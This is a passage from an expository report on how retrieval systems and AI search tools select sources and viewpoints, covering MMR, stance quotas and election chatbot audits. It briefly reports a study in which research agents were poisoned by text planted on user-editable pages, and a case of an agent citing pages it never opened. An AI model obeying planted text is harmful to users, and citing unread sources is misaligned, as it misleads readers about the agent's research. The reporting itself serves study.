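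Some systems also select by criteria that have little to do with how common a view is. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit posts and comments. Within the discussions it retrieved, the feature strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and it was more likely to use formal and directive comments than accounts of personal experience. For the parent's question, a confident list of recommendations might therefore displace an account of an emergency in which a pupil needed a phone, however many parents had posted similar accounts.

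### Searching again from other viewpoints

If one phrasing favours one side, a system can search with several. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write a range of perspectives on each question, searched for each one, and took documents from each set of results in turn. With the retriever Contriever and the Sphere collection, coverage rose from 30.6% to 33.7%. Coverage improved in six of the eight combinations of retriever and collection they tried and fell in the other two.

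Another approach changes the retriever. When a retriever uses a single query embedding, documents far from it rank low. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, trained a model that produces several query embeddings in succession and merges their results. On artificial data with five widely separated targets per query, the model found all five every time, while a model with one embedding did so for at most 21% of queries. On two sets of real questions with several factual answers, the gains were only 4% and 21%, though they were larger where the target documents lay further apart. The method may therefore help if supporters of phone bans write about exam results and opponents write about emergencies, but it would help less if both sides write about exam results, since their documents would lie close together.

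*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) describes a system that bases each new search on the answers it has already written. It first answers the question in the ordinary way and summarises the viewpoint of that answer. A language model then names a viewpoint missing from the answers so far and writes a query for it. The system searches the web, marks down documents that resemble those it has already used, and writes a new answer from that viewpoint. It then revises the answer to make sure it still addresses the question, and repeats the cycle.

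In tests with four models, including GPT-5.1, on 100 questions from each of two datasets, DIVERGE produced ten answers per question that were about twice as diverse as ten answers the same model wrote independently without searching. Judged quality fell by less than 2% on average. Ordinary retrieval made the answers less diverse than no retrieval. On political and social questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 with DIVERGE, 0.35 without retrieval and 0.22 with ordinary retrieval on a combined measure of quality and coverage that runs from 0 to 1. Rewriting the query, shuffling the documents and penalising similar ones raised the score for ordinary retrieval only to 0.34, which suggests that the search has to be organised around viewpoints from the start.

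It is less clear how well DIVERGE finds opposing sides. Hu and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings, so ten answers that supported a phone ban for ten different reasons could score well, while a claim and its negation might count as duplicates. BERDS, which checks for named perspectives, would be a better test, as would *MULTI3IR* (2026), a newer benchmark with about 105,000 questions and at least four perspectives for each. The diversity is also spread over ten answers, and the parent will probably read only one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that minority perspectives may still be underrepresented. DIVERGE searches only for viewpoints that its language model can generate, so it will probably miss other objections.

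## Whether diversity penalties and stance quotas restore the missing side

Searching again from each viewpoint takes extra searches and language model calls. A system can avoid these by choosing differently from the documents that one search has already returned, since the missing side is often among them but ranked too low. A diversity penalty favors documents that don't closely repeat those already chosen, while a stance quota reserves places for each side. The penalty is much easier to adopt. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) note that developers can switch it on with one setting in the widely used toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex, neither of which includes guidance on when to use it.

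### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard diversity penalty is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced it to remove repetition from search results and summaries. MMR fills the places one at a time. At each step it scores every remaining candidate and picks the highest:

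MMR score of d = λ × Sim₁(d, q) − (1 − λ) × (largest Sim₂(d, s) for any s in S)

Here q is the question, d is a candidate from the retriever's list, and S is the set of documents already selected. Sim₁ measures how similar the candidate is to the question, and Sim₂ measures how similar it is to a selected document s. The penalty depends only on the selected document most similar to the candidate, so a near-copy of one selected document gets the full penalty even if it is unlike all the others.

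The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, MMR reproduces the ordinary relevance ranking. At 0, relevance to the question has no effect, and MMR picks the candidate least like the documents already selected. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then searching again at about 0.7 to focus on part of it. They tried MMR on five students, four of whom chose it over ordinary ranking for their final search task. They wanted to avoid showing people the same information twice, and the formula has no term for stance.

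### A rebuttal that shares its target's wording

Suppose the parent's assistant has three places to fill and λ is 0.5. P1, P2 and P3 support a phone ban for different reasons: exam results, bullying and sleep. C1 rebuts P1's claims about exam results one by one, so it repeats much of P1's wording.

| Candidate | Similarity to question | Similarity to P1 | Similarity to P2 | Score for second place | Score for third place |
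|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | | | chosen first | |
| P2 | 0.86 | 0.40 | | 0.43 − 0.20 = 0.23 | chosen second |
| P3 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.42 − 0.225 = 0.195 | 0.42 − 0.225 = 0.195 |
| C1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.39 − 0.40 = −0.01 | 0.39 − 0.40 = −0.01 |

(The example uses different measures for the two kinds of similarity, as the formula allows. With a single cosine measure, documents this close to the question couldn't be so unlike each other.)

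The rule picks P1, P2 and P3. Once it has picked P1, no value of λ can put C1 ahead of P2 or P3, because C1 is less relevant than both and more similar to P1.

Ordinary ranking would also have left C1 out of the first three places, but with five places the penalty can exclude C1 when ordinary ranking would include it. Suppose the next candidates are two more supporting articles, P4 and P5, with similarities to the question of 0.70 and 0.68, and each has a highest similarity of 0.45 to any selected document. By relevance alone, C1 comes fourth and reaches the model. Under MMR, P4 scores 0.125 and P5 scores 0.115, so both beat C1 and all five documents support the ban. Rebuttals are especially likely to be excluded this way because they usually restate the argument they oppose, which makes them similar to documents already selected.

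### When the penalty helps

The same rebuttal, C1, is also selected if P2 and P3 are republished versions of P1. If their similarities to the question are 0.89 and 0.88, and each has a similarity of 0.98 to P1, they now score −0.045 and −0.05 for second place, so C1 takes it with −0.01. Ordinary ranking would have filled all three places with versions of one article.

Brouillette and colleagues tested the effect of such repetition on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each need two particular Wikipedia passages. The system chose five passages from about 100 candidates. Without added duplicates, ordinary ranking found 79% of the available passages it needed. MMR found 78% with a well-chosen λ, but only 59% when λ was 0.5. The researchers then added copies with the sentences reordered. At the heaviest level of duplication, ordinary ranking found 53% and MMR with a well-chosen λ found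 75%. MMR began to do better than ordinary ranking once somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of candidate pairs were near-duplicates.

They therefore recommend using the penalty selectively. Their rule estimates from the embeddings how many effectively distinct documents the top five contain, and applies the penalty only if the question needs more pieces of evidence than that. This suits factual questions with repetitive sources, but it could easily miss the parent's problem, since articles that support a ban for five different reasons may count as distinct.

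MMR did worst at finding counterarguments. In the ArguAna collection, each query is an argument and the correct result is the argument that answers it. Brouillette and colleagues measured a ranking score of 38.3 out of 100 for ordinary ranking and 0.2 for MMR with λ at 0.5. The drop may be partly an artefact. ArguAna's documents include the query arguments, and if the researchers left them in, MMR would select the query's own text first. It would then penalise every other document for resembling that text, which would roughly cancel the document's relevance score. On Touché-2020, another collection of debate arguments, MMR lowered the score from 25.2 to 10.9. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also finds that MMR consistently lowers ranking quality in collections about specialised subjects.

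These scores reward relevant documents, so they might undervalue a penalty that brings in new views. Chen and Choi measured viewpoints directly on BERDS, after choosing the best λ for each case. In four of the eight combinations of retriever and collection, MMR raised the share of questions with every perspective covered, at best from 30.6% to 33.6%. It lowered the share in the other four. In all eight, fewer of the documents selected with MMR contained any of the listed perspectives.

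Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*. They limited each method to 1,024 tokens of evidence (roughly 750 words) and measured the average share of a question's viewpoints that each method covered. Two of their benchmarks come from surveys (the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey) and two from collections of arguments (Perspectrum and ArgKP).

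| Selection method | World Values Survey | European Social Survey | Perspectrum | ArgKP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 78% | 73% | 91% | 100% |
| Random | 91% | 84% | 91% | 99% |
| MMR | 92% | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| Best possible | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

MMR beat relevance ranking on three benchmarks, but on the two surveys random selection from the same candidates did almost as well, so the similarity penalty may have added little there. Two other methods designed to avoid repetition did worse than relevance ranking on both surveys. The World Values Survey and ArgKP results cover only six questions each. On a question about corruption, MMR repeatedly selected answers that together covered only three of the four views, leaving out people who saw no corruption.

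### Penalising shared opinions

MMR can also compare documents by opinion. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) keeps the MMR formula but measures how differently two articles frame an issue. *PRISM* (2025) applies the idea to news retrieval, using embeddings that represent political leaning, and describes a trade-off between political diversity and similarity of content. In the phone example, if Sim₂ is 1 for two documents on the same side and 0 for two on opposite sides, P2 scores 0.43 − 0.50 = −0.07 for second place, and C1 takes the place with 0.39.

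Duan and colleagues instead train a ranker to predict which document will add a new viewpoint. The ranker scores each document with a weighted sum of 18 features, such as its relevance, length and similarity to those already selected. It needs viewpoint labels only for training. It covered 100% of viewpoints on the World Values Survey, 89% on the European Social Survey and 95% on Perspectrum. Each figure is higher than MMR's, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

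Another option is to label opinions before anyone searches. Agrawal and colleagues had a language model record what each document discusses, how positive or negative it is and some facts about its author, then stored this with the text so that the retriever could match it. On 48 questions about a forum for online sellers, the mix of positive and negative feeling in the top 20 documents came 18% closer to that of the whole forum, measured by Wasserstein distance. But improving the balance of opinions can worsen the balance of people represented, and here the share of business-size categories included fell from 78% to 68%.

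### The stance quota in an experiment

A quota guarantees places to each side if the stance labels are right and the documents exist. Yang and colleagues tested one on 210 questions, five on each of 42 contested topics. Their collection included arguments from ProCon.org for and against each topic. They added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, all on the same side. These extra documents were machine-written but drew on real ProCon material. Two people checked 252 of the 588 and judged that the sources supported every factual claim in them.

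Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions from the top five documents, and the stance scores of its answers moved further as the share of added documents rose:

| Added documents as a share of a topic's ProCon documents | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

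At the highest level, the added documents made up less than a fifth of a topic's ProCon arguments, but on average they filled 1.74 of the five places when they supported the claim and 1.42 when they opposed it. The ranking therefore increased the imbalance before the model wrote anything.

The quota needs a program that can recognise stance. Yang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a small language model with 355 million parameters, starting from a version already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They tested it only on topics it had not been trained on. It labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly, and most of its errors were between support and opposition. Labelling 20 documents took about a second without a graphics processor and 0.09 seconds with one, which is about 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer.

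The program fills the quota of two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document from the top 20, and searches down to rank 50 if a group is short. If it still can't fill a place, it uses the next document in the ranking, whatever its stance. In some conditions the researchers also gave Claude a balancing instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and not to let a long or emphatic document drive its conclusion.

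At the highest share of added documents, the answers had these stance scores:

| Method | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR with λ = 0.5 | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Stance quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Top five with balancing instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Stance quota with balancing instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

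The quota reduced the shifts more than the instruction did. Alone, it removed more than half of the shift towards support and left no clear shift towards opposition. The instruction alone removed about a third of the shift towards support but only a tenth of the shift towards opposition. Together, they brought the shifts close to zero. The improvement from combining them was statistically clear at the three higher shares of added documents but not at 6.4%.

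The combination also worked with writing models from four other companies:

| Writing model | Supporting documents added: top five | Supporting: quota and instruction | Opposing documents added: top five | Opposing: quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
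| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

The improvement was unclear only for Gemma with opposing documents, where there was little bias to remove. When the added documents supported the claim, all four models still leaned slightly towards support. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be due to the models' own leanings, the judge's labels or differences in style between the two sets of added documents.

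These averages are unlikely to come from strongly supporting and strongly opposing answers that cancel each other out, because the published margins of error are too narrow for that. Most of the four models' answers must have been neutral.

### How much of the improvement comes from counting sides

The quota's advantage over MMR is less certain than it looks from the averages. The quota clearly beat MMR, by 0.187, when opposing documents were added, but the two differed by only 0.043 when supporting documents were added, well within the margin of error. The quota could also search down to rank 50, while MMR had to choose from the top 20, so some of the quota's advantage may come from the longer search. Giving both methods the same candidates would show whether it does.

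Yang and colleagues also tested MMR at only one value of λ and never combined it with the balancing instruction. That instruction lowered the quota's score by another 0.129 when supporting documents were added, and it might have had a similar effect on MMR. The near-zero scores therefore show that a quota with an instruction works, but not that the quota is necessary.

The conditions may have favoured MMR too. It selected slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, 1.05 against 1.18 for supporting documents and 0.90 against 0.99 for opposing ones. The added documents resembled each other a little more than the human-written arguments did, which would have made them easier for a similarity penalty to exclude. MMR might exclude fewer one-sided documents by unrelated authors. Yet even with fewer of the added opposing documents, the answers based on MMR's selection leaned further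 towards the opposing side than the quota's did. Having both sides in the set evidently matters more than limiting the number of suspect documents.

### When the labels are wrong

Stance labels can make a set look balanced when it isn't. On whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote, the quota selected two documents labelled as supporting the machines, two labelled as opposing them and one labelled as neutral. Four actually supported the machines and none opposed them. The two mislabelled documents argued for the machines by attacking online voting, which the detector mistook for opposition to the machines. The quota had increased the number of added documents from three to four. An article that argued for a full phone ban by calling a weaker rule a disaster might be mislabelled in the same way.

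At least one of the five documents was mislabelled for 64 of the 210 questions when supporting documents had been added, and for 49 when opposing documents had been added. These errors had no clear effect except when opposing documents had been added and the quota was used without the instruction. In that case, answers to questions with a labelling error leaned 0.237 further towards the opposing side.

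Labeling errors become more serious as one side becomes rarer. Suppose every document either supports or opposes a ban, and a detector labels 90% of them correctly. In the parent's collection of 14 supporting and six opposing documents, it would on average label 5.4 opposing documents and 1.4 supporting ones as "opposing", so about a fifth of the documents with that label would be on the wrong side. In a collection of 18 supporting and two opposing documents, the averages would be 1.8 and 1.8, so half would be on the wrong side. Quotas are therefore least reliable when one side is rare, which is also when ordinary ranking is most likely to leave that side out.

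### When the collection lacks a side

A reranker can select only documents that the retriever returned. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the program failed to fill the quota in ten of 420 cases, each time because it found no neutral document. For example, on whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription, the top 20 contained 11 supporting documents and nine opposing ones, and the program found no neutral document down to rank 50. It therefore chose three supporting and two opposing documents, and the answer supported the idea.

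The program could always fill the quota from both sides because ProCon supplies both for every topic. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether selection can undo the effect of extra one-sided documents, but it provides little evidence about questions for which one side is almost absent. If source filters had removed all six opposing documents from the parent's collection, the program would fill all five places with supporting ones. But it could detect the shortage, and a developer could then have it search again or tell the writing model that it had found no opposing sources.

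### Instructions to weigh both sides

When Yang and colleagues tested the balancing instruction alone, they told the model to use only the retrieved documents and forbade it to say that they were insufficient. A model whose training included a good objection couldn't mention it or warn the reader that something might be missing. The weak result shows that an instruction can't supply evidence that the model isn't allowed to add. It doesn't show how well a model would do if it could draw on its training or search again, which is what correcting the writing model would involve in practice.

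The neutrality instruction that Lai and colleagues tested made answers less complete even when the selected articles were politically balanced. A longer instruction, which described left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting and asked for balanced coverage, had a similar effect on Qwen2 7B. Training that model to prefer less slanted answers had a larger effect. It reduced slanted facts from 10% to 2% of the answers' content, but the share of other relevant facts that the answers included fell from 54% to 21%, so the model was mostly writing less. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions without leaving out as many relevant facts.

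Writing in stages might avoid some of that loss. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), researchers produced balanced answers by generating two responses first and then asking a model to write an answer that included both perspectives. They were testing how much approval two-sided answers can win, not showing how the models ordinarily behave. The parent's assistant could similarly draft the case for a ban from supporting documents and the case against it from opposing ones, then combine the drafts. If it found no opposing documents, the empty second draft would make the gap obvious.

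### Costs and gains without added documents

A quota has to pass over some higher-ranked documents, but the loss of relevance can be very small. When supporting documents had a slight scoring advantage in the earlier example, the top five all supported a phone ban, and their average similarity to the question was 0.858. The quota would replace the fourth and fifth with the two best opposing documents. It would keep the third because the collection has no neutral document to take its place. The average similarity would fall only to 0.854. If the best opposing document were much less relevant, the quota would still include it, and the average would fall further.

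Yang and colleagues compared answers from the original collection, before they added any documents, with and without the quota and instruction. GPT-5.4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them:

| Quality of the answer | Top five | Quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 4.72 | 4.88 |
| Support from its sources | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Accuracy | 4.79 | 4.76 |
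| Coverage of relevant arguments | 4.00 | 4.51 |

The answers covered more of the arguments and were slightly more relevant, and the small declines in source support and accuracy were within the margins of error. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also found better coverage, by 0.35 and 0.43 points, while GPT-5.4's ratings of the same pairs showed a larger improvement of 0.74. Average stance hardly changed, from +0.043 to +0.033, so answers from the top five documents were already close to balanced on average, even though they often left out arguments that the individual reader would have wanted. These results don't settle whether two documents per side is the right number when the evidence is uneven. The comparison also changed the documents and the instruction together, so it can't show which of them improved coverage.

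## Which sources reach the model in working systems

Unlike the collection that Yang and colleagues built, the web doesn't guarantee a working assistant both sides of a question. Publishers, AI companies and rating firms have each closed off parts of it for their own reasons, and any of these source filters can remove a viewpoint as a side effect:

| Filter | Who sets it | Usual purpose | What the model may miss |
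|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler ban | Publisher | Control over its articles and the income from them | Newspaper reporting and comment |
| Paywall | Publisher | Subscription income | Details and caveats below the opening paragraphs |
| Licensing deal | Publisher and AI company | Payment for one, lawful access for the other | Views found mainly in outlets too small to negotiate |
| Rating or blocklist | Rating firm, AI company or developer | Accuracy | New, small or openly partisan outlets, and personal accounts on forums |
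| Search index | AI company | Speed, cost and quality of results | Pages that the index lacks |
| Language | The user, and the model that writes the queries | None | Debates that people conduct mainly in another language |

The last column is mostly inference, because the available comparisons of blocked and open sources look at their reliability, not their stance.

### Bans on AI crawlers

A website states its rules for automated readers, or crawlers, in a text file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, though the large AI companies' crawlers generally obey it. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. They started with 3,369 reputable and 710 misinformation sites, using grades from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets on political bias and factual accuracy.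 They then looked for complete bans on any of 63 AI crawlers:

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Banned at least one AI crawler, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
| Banned at least one AI crawler, May 2025 | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in the file | 15.5 | 0.77 |

These figures include crawlers that only gather training data, and banning those doesn't necessarily affect a search made today. Bans on ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages during a conversation, are a better guide. About 45% of the reputable sites banned it, while each AI crawler was banned by fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. If 80 pages from reputable sites and 20 from misinformation sites were relevant to a question, bans at rates of 45% and 5% would leave 44 and 19, raising the misinformation sites' share from 20% to about 30%.

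Some sites also refuse a crawler's requests outright, and reputable and misinformation sites did so at similar rates. Steinacker-Olsztyn's group requested home pages under the name of ClaudeBot, an Anthropic crawler, and was refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. In their robots.txt files, 42% of the reputable sites and 3% of the misinformation sites had banned ClaudeBot. A version of ClaudeBot that obeyed every file would therefore lose at least 42% of the reputable sites and about a quarter of the misinformation sites. That gap is still clear, but it is much smaller than the gap in the files alone.

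NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, found a similar pattern among the 500 news sites with the most reader engagement. Many high-scoring sites restricted AI crawlers, while low-scoring ones remained open to them.

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) had five models search the web and recommend one of 11 parties to invented voters in Japan's February 2026 general election. Models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communist Party if the voter opposed amending the constitution, although two other parties were equally left-wing on the issue. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party runs an open website with its own newspaper, while Japan's major news outlets block AI crawlers. Party sites, mainly the Communist Party's, were the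 most-cited kind of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers were in 13%.

Other figures in the same study weaken this explanation. The two versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, yet they moved furthest towards the Communist Party. The bans evidently hadn't kept the newspapers out of Grok's answers. Miyazaki and Hall's warning is more convincing as a prediction that if AI companies fully obeyed the bans, their models would have to rely more on party websites and social media.

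Publishers' bans can fail in other ways too. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested whether eight AI search tools could identify 200 articles by 20 publishers from short excerpts. Several tools seemed to bypass publishers' bans, and some cited republished copies of articles instead of the originals. An article may therefore reach a model through a news aggregator even if the newspaper's own site is closed to it.

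### Licences, paywalls and deleted pages

Some of those 20 publishers had licensing deals with AI companies, but a deal did not guarantee that a tool would cite their articles accurately. The products have changed since then. A licence only permits a company to use an article, and the retriever still has to find it and rank it highly. Licensing would affect balance if a company favoured licensed material, since a large newspaper can negotiate a deal more easily than a parents' group or a head teacher with a blog.

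Paywalls usually leave a headline and a few sentences visible, and a search engine can return these as a snippet. A model that writes from snippets may cite an article without having most of its text. On the parent's question, the visible sentences might report better exam results after a phone ban, while the doubts about the study are behind the paywall.

A site's owner can also delete pages. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), the Trump administration removed publications about election security. When researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, asked chatbots about elections, some links in the answers were broken, and many of the broken links had led to government sources.

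### Search indexes and languages

Each AI company decides which search index its product uses, so the same question can bring up different pages in different products. A company may build its own index or pay to use another company's. The effect of this choice is hard to isolate in tests because products also write different queries and rank results differently.

The user's language affects both the queries and the pages that match them. A parent who asks about phone bans in Spanish might get a debate about schools in Madrid or Mexico City, where the laws and arguments are different. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers about US elections from seven AI products, which found significant gaps between the answers to English and Spanish questions. Those gaps could come from the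 sources or from the writing, and less accurate answers in one language are not necessarily more one-sided.

### Five models and 35 Senate races

The most detailed comparison of working systems covers the 2026 US midterm elections. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, a study published by the newsletter Free Systems, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five leading models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They repeated this every day for the 18 days before the election and recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day.

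The models differed first in what they searched for. Grok searched for the candidates, the main issues and how to vote. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for just 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini concentrated on the positions and rarely looked for polls. These choices narrow the evidence before any of it is ranked, since a search for polls is unlikely to bring up a candidate's tax plan.

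About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never campaign or government sites. A campaign site presents only one candidate's case, so citing these sites is balanced only if GPT uses those of both candidates.

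Each model also cited a different news outlet most often: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that combines polls.

When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources. Miyazaki and Thompson conclude that there was no single AI view of the election. Voters who used different products certainly saw different references, but different references can support similar answers, since many outlets republish the same agency reports. Also, if two of GPT's own answers to the same question shared only 10% of their sources, a similar overlap between GPT and Claude would be little evidence of a difference between the products.

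Other questions can produce a very different mix of sources. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on election prompts were what marketers call "earned" domains, mainly news outlets. Across all of Evertune's prompts in July, the figure was 41%. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, government and campaign sites alone made up more than two-fifths of GPT's citations, leaving less than 60% for news and everything else. AI companies may have steered their models towards trusted sources on elections, as Evertune suggests, but a search about a current election would turn up more news than most other searches anyway.

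### Partisan sites that look like local news

Political groups have begun to publish websites that resemble local newspapers. In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico Magazine of how often seven chatbots cited such sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and the 168 answers amount to 24 per chatbot:

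| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Overall, 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site. The gap between Copilot and Gemini is only three answers, which could easily be chance. The prompts involved these sites, so the overall rate may be higher than voters would see with their own questions.

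Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These add up to exactly 48.2%, so no answer cited partisan sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period, which could explain the difference without any bias in the chatbots. Dividing the citations by the number of articles each network published would help test this.

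NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells source ratings, and its $4.95-a-month browser extension displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

In October, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT's answers used a group of these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the group in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in that person's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed that candidate first and cited the Beacon.

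Chatbots also cite a site on the other political side, the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide that one person controls. In Washington Post tests quoted by Werdmuller (2026) in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Copilot cited it in 75% of its answers about the election and ChatGPT in 22%. NPR and the Post asked different questions, so their tests can't show which side ChatGPT favours overall, but they do show that a small publisher can supply much of a chatbot's evidence on a subject that few others cover.

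### Accuracy and political tilt

Critics suspect that the institutions usually considered reliable lean to one side, which would complicate the obvious response of removing unreliable sources. RealClearPolitics' *The Algorithmic Tilt* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI systems draw mainly on mainstream news, elite universities, corporate press releases and online encyclopedias. It says these sources have moved steadily to the left and that AI systems repeat their omissions as established truth. The article offers no measurements and doesn't discuss ratings. If its argument were correct, filtering sources by a rating that favoured those institutions would remove conservative views in the name of accuracy.

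Those who favour ratings can reply that bad sources lead to false answers. Steinacker-Olsztyn's group cite a 2025 NewsGuard audit, which found false information in 28% of 11 leading models' responses to prompts about known false claims. The audit doesn't show how many of these errors a source filter would have prevented.

Accuracy and balance can also fail separately. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Forum AI judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed without containing a factual error. A filter based only on accuracy might do little to improve these answers, and it would keep the Kalamazoo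 Beacon if all 16 of its stories were true.

A source list can improve accuracy and still tilt the answers, depending on how its compilers choose the sources. In the study of crawler bans, for example, the reputable group included only outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check labelled pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre. This was a reasonable way to define a comparison group, but a search assistant that used the same rule would exclude outlets further to the left or right even if their reporting was accurate.

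Researchers could test the complaint against the reply by having one model answer the same contested questions from three sets of sources: all of them, those with high accuracy grades, and those that also met the limits on bias. They would score the answers for accuracy and stance. If selecting sources by accuracy grade reduced errors without changing the stance, and adding the limits on bias changed the stance without reducing errors further, the complaint would be right about the limits but wrong about the grades. The grades themselves might be biased, so people from different parties should also check a sample of articles without knowing who published them.

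Removing a whole type of source also has drawbacks. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied pages the public can write on, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Across 176 questions, these made up 17% to 23% of the pages three open research agents retrieved. Dropping them protected the agents from planted text but lowered the quality of the reports. On the parent's question, such a filter would remove parents' accounts of emergencies, which might be among the best evidence against a ban.

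### Searched, read and cited

An agent's citations don't show all of its research. The agent may search for something and find nothing, find a page and not open it, or read a page and leave it out of the references. In the Japanese study, all five models had web search, but Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1% of its answers, compared with 92.2% for GPT-5 Mini. Counting citations would suggest that Gemini had read almost nothing. Citation counts can also overstate what an agent read, since the Anthropic agent that Sharma and Suchdev tested cited pages it had never opened.

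Zhang and colleagues counted separately whether an agent received a page, whether its report cited the page, and whether the report mentioned what the page recommended. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research, less than their share of the pages that the open agents retrieved. But these are different systems, so the gap doesn't show that agents discard such pages after reading them.

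Citations can also point to the wrong cause of an imbalance. Suppose that crawler bans close four of the six documents that oppose a phone ban. The assistant can then open 14 supporting documents and two opposing ones, and cites four supporting and one opposing:

| Stage | Supporting | Opposing | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents on the web | 14 | 6 | +0.4 |
| Documents the assistant can open | 14 | 2 | +0.75 |
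| Documents it cites | 4 | 1 | +0.6 |

The ranking reduced the lean, but comparing only the citations with the whole web would make the ranking look like the cause. Finding the real cause requires a log that includes the pages the system could not open.

### The same request, repeated

Sources also change from one run to the next. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that anyone who repeats one of its audits weeks or months later will probably get different outputs, for reasons including the timing and the user's subscription, location and language. In the Washington Post's first round of tests, Claude relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations. In the second round, it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief.

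How much the sources vary depends heavily on the system. The Anthropic agent that compared Microsoft and Alphabet had a source overlap of 5%, so two reports with 35 sources each shared only two or three. By comparison, two runs that each picked five of the parent's 20 documents at random would share 1.25 on average, or a quarter of each set. The OpenAI agent, which mostly cited the same few documents, varied far less.

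An agent can run many different searches and still depend on the same few pages. OmniThink, one of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

Repeating a request can reveal an omission that happened by chance. A random draw has a 13% chance of missing the opposing side of the parent's question, but the chance that three independent draws all miss it is about 0.2%. If a source filter had removed all six opposing documents, every run would miss them.

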